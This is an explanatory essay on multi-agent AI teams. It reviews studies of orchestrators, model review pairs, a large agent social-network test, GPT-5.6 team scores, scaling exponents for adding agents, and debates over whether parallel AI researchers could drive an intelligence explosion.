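The gains range from 4.7 to 18.0 points on Humanity's Last Exam and from 0.6 to 14.0 points on LiveCodeBench. Stronger models gained less on LiveCodeBench, but DeepSeek had almost no room to improve there. On Humanity's Last Exam, the harder test, ODSA eliminated 35% of DeepSeek's failures, 31% of Gemma's and 9% of GPT-OSS's, so the strongest model, DeepSeek, benefited at least as much as the others. It gained 13.3 points even though a single call already solved more than 45% of the questions, the level above which Kim and colleagues expect teams to do harm. These figures are rough because each test had only 50 problems, so one problem is worth two points.

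Weaker models with ODSA scored lower than a single call to a stronger model, DeepSeek, and cost between five and seven times as much. This was true of both Gemma and GPT-OSS, on both Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Gemma with ODSA scored 60.7% at $0.046 per problem, while one call to DeepSeek scored 62.0% at $0.007.

It is also unclear how much the orchestrator's decisions matter. ODSA gained 9.0 points on average, while a simpler method, in which a final call reads a fixed number of independent attempts and writes a new answer, gained 7.4 at about the same cost. When Meng and Zhang removed the final check, Gemma's score rose by 3.3 points and its cost halved. When they stopped the orchestrator from naming approaches, GPT-OSS gained 7.3 points and DeepSeek lost 3.3. ODSA's clearest advantage is in choosing an answer. When at least one solution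 in its collection was correct, it returned a correct answer about 81% of the time, compared with 53% to 69% for majority voting.

The FrontierMath and First Proof results for research mathematics are similar. Neither 32 runs of GPT-5 nor an expensive harness running on Kimi K3 matched a stronger model working alone.

### Coordination or access to the best member?

A team can also combine different models. Such a team may beat its weaker members just because it includes a stronger one, so it should be compared with the strongest member working alone.

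In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) made this comparison with 48 pairs of open models. One model answered a question, and the other kept or corrected the answer. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to mathematics questions, the final answers were 33.2 points more accurate than Llama's but 6.4 points less accurate than the answers Qwen gave alone. Each model in a pair took a turn as reviewer, and only nine of the 96 combinations beat the stronger model alone.

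The reviewers relied too much on the answers they reviewed. One question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, which means counting the primes up to 31. Qwen found all 11 by itself, but when it reviewed Llama's answer, it copied a list that stopped at 29 and answered 10. On questions that a stronger reviewer could solve alone but the first model got wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time.

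On average, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on 7.5% of questions, so a perfect choice between their independent answers could add at most 7.5 points to the stronger model's accuracy. A simple selector beat review at lower cost, but in Zhang and Shrestha's averages it scored only about one point higher than the stronger model alone, missing most of the possible gain.

Larger mixed teams have a similar problem. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave an orchestrator seven models to consult and a description of each one's strengths. It normally consulted two at a time. The team scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than the best single model on four tests and 1.1 points lower on another. On LiveCodeBench, the team scored 77.9% and its best member 76.5%, even though for 90.5% of the problems at least one member had the right answer.

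Consulting more models made the results worse. In a test with 25 available models, the orchestrator's accuracy on short programming tasks fell from 82.8% when it consulted two to 60.3% when it consulted eight. Reading the models' full reasoning instead of only their answers also lowered its score, from 95.3% to 78.7% in one mathematics test.

The most ambitious of these systems trains the orchestrator. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a model, an instruction in ordinary language and whether that model can see the earlier results. The Conductor might ask one model to design an algorithm and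 another to turn it into code. The researchers trained it on only 960 problems and gave the highest reward to plans that led to a right answer.

The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model. Nielsen and colleagues also ran it with GPT-5 as its only worker on three of the tests, which helps separate the effect of coordination from that of access to other models.

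| Arrangement | Average on three tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 68.6% |
| Conductor with GPT-5 as its only worker | 69.8% |
| The best single model for each test | 71.0% |
| Conductor with all its workers | 72.9% |

Directing copies of GPT-5 added 1.2 points, and access to the other models added another 3.1. Using the best single model for each test would have gained 2.4 of these 4.3 points without a team. The other 1.9 may come from choosing a model for each question, from combining the models' work, or from making about three calls instead of one. The plans themselves can help, at least when the workers do little thinking. On a test of general knowledge with almost no thinking allowed, the Conductor scored 93.1% at $0.009 per question, while a vote among five GPT-5 answers scored 91.3% and cost about 50% more.

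### Two million agents without a shared task

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large population of AI agents would solve hard problems without anyone organising it. They posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than two million members. They used accounts that looked like those of ordinary agents, then read the comments.

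The discussions reached the right answer on 0.14% of the questions, or about three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Both are among the models that agents on the site use most often.

The main reason is that 98.4% of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that did get comments, the discussions were right 8.6% of the time and the single models 14.3% and 20.0%, a difference of only two to four questions. Most comments were superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting post.

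Two easier tests confirmed that the agents mostly failed to take part. In one, the facts needed for a school mathematics problem were spread over several comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from other agents, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were right. In the other, agents only had to continue a count, and 35 of 50 posts got no response.

This is weak evidence about what two million agents could do if an orchestrator gave them a problem, because nobody had assigned these agents the questions or given them a reason to answer. It does show that putting capable agents in the same place is not enough to make them work as a team.

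### A temporary aid or a trained skill?

A better model may make a team unnecessary, so a developer who builds an elaborate harness to get a few extra points may find that the next model gets them with one call. For example, the Conductor's lead over its best worker was much larger when the workers could do little thinking. On AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, the lead was 20 points under tight limits but only 2.5 points when the models could think at length. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 6.8 points to 1.0. The Conductor's plans had partly made up for reasoning that the workers could do themselves when allowed to think for longer.

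Epoch AI's argument for training teams supports part of this view. Epoch AI compares hand-written team instructions to the old practice of telling a model to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once developers trained models to reason. It also thinks future models might do parallel work internally, without separate agents.

But several later results support Epoch AI's prediction that developers would train models to coordinate. Nielsen and colleagues replaced their small Conductor with GPT-5, which had no special training for the role. GPT-5 averaged 60.0% on four tests as an orchestrator with all seven workers available, compared with 72.2% when it worked alone. It relied too much on weak models, for example to check final answers. The trained Conductor scored 75.6%. A model that solves problems well therefore doesn't necessarily coordinate others well, and a much smaller model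 can learn to coordinate better.

General ability still helps a trained orchestrator. A Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to choose the same workers as the larger one, but wrote less useful instructions and got worse results. In Anthropic's tests of its own models, the newest were far better at pooling facts, which also suggests that better models can make better teams.

Training can also make larger teams worthwhile. In Xu and colleagues' searches, the untrained team got worse when it grew to ten sub-agents, probably because the lead agent could not reconcile their conflicting reports. The trained team was still improving when it reached ten. The training took about 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, which is a lot for such a small model.

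Hu and colleagues trained their model in a related skill, finding errors in several conclusions and combining the useful parts. They showed it mostly wrong conclusions from its own copies, so picking the most common answer would usually have failed. As training went on, the model more often reached the right answer even when every conclusion it had read was wrong. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes training another small model with the same method, using sets of 16 to 24 of its own attempts.

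In these systems, a single trained model plays every role, but the harness still has to run many copies of it. A further step is to train a model until one agent can do what the team did. Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model already reasons better when it simulates several points of view within one answer. Xu and colleagues test the idea more directly by also training a single agent on the same data as their team.

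| Kind of task | One agent, untrained | Team, untrained | One agent, trained | Team, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with short answers | 48.3% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Large tables (individual entries) | 20.1% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 40.0% |

On short questions, the trained single agent beat the untrained team and came within two points of the trained one, so one better-trained agent could provide most of what the team had added. On large tables, the trained single agent did not match the untrained team, and the team's lead was as large after training as before. Xu and colleagues attribute the single agent's difficulty to its context, which fills up with material from earlier parts of the search. A model that reasons better may still run out of context, so teams will probably remain useful longest on work too broad for one agent's context.

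## What do these systems show about how AI capability grows?

Developers can train one agent to do much of what a team did, but they can then run many copies of the improved agent. Adding agents is therefore a third way to raise capability, besides using more computation in training and letting a model think longer. Researchers have measured its effect far less than the effects of the other two.

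### What a scaling curve needs

A scaling curve shows how a result changes as one input rises and everything else stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains such curves for reasoning effort instead of a single score for each test. To produce a curve for the number of agents, an experimenter keeps the model, task and harness fixed and runs one agent, then two, four, eight and so on. The experimenter repeats the run several times at each team size, because results vary, and reports the total tokens used at each size.

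Without the total token count, readers can't distinguish between two different experiments. In one, each agent gets a million tokens, so a team of eight uses eight million, and the curve shows what a customer gains by paying for more agents. In the other, the whole team shares a million tokens, so each of the eight agents gets 125,000, and the curve shows whether dividing the budget works better than giving it all to one agent. A team can do well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

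The choice of score matters too. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. It scores a run either by the share of steps finished or by the best result among them. Near the start of a simulated project, about five in six changes improve on the version they modify, but at the end only about one in three do. A larger team could therefore finish many more steps without improving its best result by much.

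### GPT‑5.6 with one, four and 16 agents

OpenAI has published part of such a curve for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Its launch charts compare one agent with the four agents of the ultra setting on three tests. For the first two tests below, the charts also include teams of 16.

| Test | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.6 Sol, one agent | GPT‑5.6 Sol, ultra (four agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 84.4% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
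| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 45.8% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.6% | 88.8% | 91.9% |

Going from one agent to four raised scores by 1.8 to 3.1 points, which cut the failure rate by 11% to 28%. Going from GPT‑5.5 to Sol raised scores more on every test, though only slightly more on Terminal-Bench (3.2 points compared with 3.1).

These comparisons do not hold compute fixed, so the scores alone do not show whether a single agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens. OpenAI describes ultra as using more tokens to get better and faster results. OpenAI's time estimates follow the root agent, while its token and cost totals include all the agents. This is sensible because a customer waits for the root agent but pays for all of them. Both the times and the costs come from simulations, so actual runs may differ.

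Other companies' figures are less informative about the shape of the curve. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's 2025 team of research agents scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test, but attributes many such improvements to the extra tokens that teams use. Moonshot's advertised speedup for Kimi's swarm stayed the same when the maximum number of sub-agents tripled, but that figure measures time rather than the difficulty of the problems solved.

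### How much work is another agent worth?

The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to express the value of extra agents as one number. According to *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), he found that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore wrote about half as much as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in about half the time.

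To put this in a formula, suppose that *k* agents write *t* tokens each. Together they get as far as one agent that writes

*t* × *k*^*λ*

tokens. Economists use the same exponent, *λ*, for human researchers and call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people working side by side get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. If four agents do the work of one agent that writes twice as much, 4^*λ* = 2 and *λ* is 0.5. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as many tokens from one agent, which puts *λ* between about 0.5 and 0.7.

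| Number of agents | Equivalent running time of one agent, *λ* = 0.5 | Equivalent running time of one agent, *λ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times as long | 2.6 times as long |
| 16 | 4 times | 7 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times |

By this formula, 10,000 agents would get as far in one day as a single agent would in 100 to 631 days, but they would use 16 to 100 times as many tokens. If *λ* is between 0 and 1, a team beats one agent given the same amount of time but loses to one agent given the same total number of tokens. A team would need a *λ* above 1 to beat both.

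The formula also assumes that one agent can keep making good use of extra tokens, which is doubtful once the work no longer fits into its context. In Park and colleagues' game SB26, a few teams succeeded where a single agent with as many moves never did, so no running time for one agent was clearly equivalent to a team's. The last row of the table is a large extrapolation from a team of four to a team of 10,000, rather than a measurement.

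*λ* is also unlikely to stay the same from one model to the next. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, writes of once expecting that people would need to organise agents as carefully as they organise a company, but now thinks models can learn to organise work too. If so, better training raises the value of each additional agent, and a curve measured on one model will soon be out of date.

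### How forecasts discount parallel researchers

The same exponent appears in forecasts of what will happen when AI systems do AI research. In a standard growth model,

speed of progress is proportional to *N*^*λ* / *D*

where *N* is the number of researchers, human or artificial, and *D* is the difficulty of the next improvement. *D* grows as the easier ideas run out. Suppose automation takes a laboratory from the equivalent of 100 researchers to 10,000. With *λ* = 0.5, its research speeds up tenfold, not a hundredfold, before any allowance for harder ideas. With *λ* = 0.7, it speeds up 25-fold.

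Such models can produce an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. This process accelerates if the additional researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Forecasters usually use historical data to judge whether they will. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort on them has grown, the models predict that automated research will accelerate.

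Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that *N*^*λ* grows without limit as *N* increases. With *λ* = 0.5, a million researchers work 1,000 times as fast as one, and a trillion work a million times as fast. Yet no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds, and each round depends on the results of the one before.

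Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore proposes that progress depends on the number of researchers only up to a ceiling, which is the number who can usefully work at once with current tools. If that ceiling is 10,000 and *λ* is 0.5, a million researchers make progress 100 times as fast as one researcher, compared with 1,000 times as fast without the ceiling. Adding another billion researchers would not speed up progress until someone raised the ceiling.

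Raising it takes research as well, for example into better simulators or better ways to organise agents. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual forecast stands.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later and more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

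Part of the limit comes from experiments, because training a model involves long sequences of computations that have to happen in order. Chai's simulations give a rough idea of the effect. Chai fitted the shape of the networks to two real searches for ways to train AI models, one for a language model and one for an image generator. A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step in the last layer takes ten times as long as one in the first. With these settings, one agent would need about 3,000 units of time to finish every step, while the longest chain takes about 94, so even an unlimited team could finish only about 30 times as fast. Real research doesn't have to complete every step, though, and separate teams can explore different networks.

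The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do and learn from each other's results. Trammell thinks artificial researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with the same knowledge and context as its colleagues. Easier coordination could give research a large one-time boost, but it would not remove the limit. Copies also share biases. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. However, developers may eventually make agents that are more varied than people.

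Trammell says researchers have barely studied how high the ceiling is or how fast it can rise. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and compare their progress over the same period. This could show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

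### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the returns from adding agents are already known to be much smaller than the forecasts assume. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents mainly help by getting through many problems sooner. On harder problems, the gains shrink very quickly as the team grows and may stop altogether. Naam does not expect even billions of copies of today's models to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide them up.

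Naam compares the gains seen in experiments with those assumed in models of self-improving AI. Naam's charts scale each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one. The curves are already far apart at 100 agents, and when Naam extends them to a billion, the assumed gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experimental ones.

A calculation shows how such a gap can arise. With *λ* = 0.5, ten agents do 3.16 times the work of one, a gain of 2.16. A billion agents do 31,623 times the work of one, a gain about 14,600 times as large. If each tenfold increase in agents instead adds the same amount of work, a billion agents gain only nine times as much as ten do. If the gains level off, the total gain is even smaller.

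However, the curves can differ this much without contradicting each other, because the forecasts are about the speed of research, while most experiments measure the share of problems solved. Suppose a test score rises by ten points each time one agent works ten times as long. With *λ* = 0.5, it takes 100 times as many agents to add those ten points. A billion agents do as much work as one agent running for 31,623 times as long, but they add only 45 points. A chart of test scores would seem to show sharply diminishing returns, even though *λ* stayed at 0.5. To test the forecasts, an experimenter would have to convert scores into equivalent work, as Ord does. Ord had hoped to find a lower *λ*, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but did not.

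Naam also draws on evidence beyond agent teams. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Among other evidence, Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens thus went with about 7% more experiments.

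This striking figure is weak evidence about *λ*, because the number of experiments depends on how many chips are available, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing or analysing experiments better. In its GPT‑5.6 announcement, OpenAI reports that internal token use by agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, but it also warns that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

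Naam ends the essay on agents with a list of things to track and predictions about a natural experiment in newly released data from Anthropic. Evidence from inside the laboratories would be especially useful, but much of it is confidential. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

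### Replies to Naam

Small trials, in which agents write a few thousand tokens each, may be a poor guide to how teams perform on long proofs, where each lemma that passes a check can help every agent. The Navier–Stokes run succeeded on a long proof of this kind, but without a smaller team for comparison, it doesn't show how much performance improves with team size.

Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence also becomes less clear on long problems. If one agent would need ten years to find a proof and a team would need a month, the team makes the problem solvable in practice. The distinction is clearer for problems that need an idea no copy of the model would have, however long it worked.

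Some evidence suggests that gains can grow with team size. In Park and colleagues' games, a team of three did as well as about four times as many independent agents, and a team of five did as well as nearly seven times as many. But two team sizes are too few to establish a trend, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments scores fell when teams grew from 64 to 100 agents. Anthropic nevertheless predicts that agents that specialise and coordinate will outperform uncoordinated ones at finding security flaws. In that security test, though, one agent's mistake did not spoil another's work, so coordination was easier than in a large software project.

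*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. It points to earlier transitions in which individuals came to depend on larger groups, such as the emergence of multicellular life and the evolution of culture. These examples make it plausible that organisation can produce new abilities, but a developer can't use them to predict what one more agent would add to a large group.

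The economist Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's essays on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much. In a preface to Naam's essay on agents, Smith points out that the models themselves are improving steadily and quickly, with or without swarms. The results for GPT‑5.6 fit this view, since one new generation of the model raised scores more than three additional agents did. Smith's point does not answer Naam's claim about copies of today's models, but it limits what follows from that claim, because each new model can start from a higher score even if adding agents helps little.

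### What a team's score means

A team's benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the number of agents and the budget, but it is easy to mistake for a score of the model alone. In the text of the GPT‑5.6 announcement, OpenAI credits Sol with 92.2% on BrowseComp, but the company's table lists 90.4% for Sol and 92.2% for ultra, the team setting. The higher figure is 4.2 points above the 88% listed for Claude Mythos 5, and 1.8 of those points come from switching to the team setting.

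The harness can affect scores as much as the extra agents do. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists two results for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.9% and 82.7%, from different harnesses. This 3.8-point difference is larger than the 3.1 points that ultra added to Sol's score on the same test.

Whether a small gain is worthwhile depends on its cost. Suppose one Sol agent costs $1 per Terminal-Bench task and a team of four costs $4. At the published success rates, single agents would solve 888 of 1,000 tasks for $1,000, and teams would solve 919 for $4,000. The 31 additional solutions would cost about $97 each. That is worth paying if each one prevents an expensive failure, but not if a person could do the same task for $20.

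Reporting scores without costs can also hide progress. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares an old and a new version of Cursor's swarm on building the database program SQLite from scratch. Better coordination let the new version reach similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

The number of agents also matters for safety tests. On SEC-Bench Pro, where a higher score means a system can demonstrate more security flaws, four agents scored 3.1 points higher than one. OpenAI lets developers use even more agents, so testing a single agent can underestimate what a customer with a large budget could do with the same model. Safety tests that report results and costs for several team sizes would show how quickly the risk grows and who could afford the larger teams.
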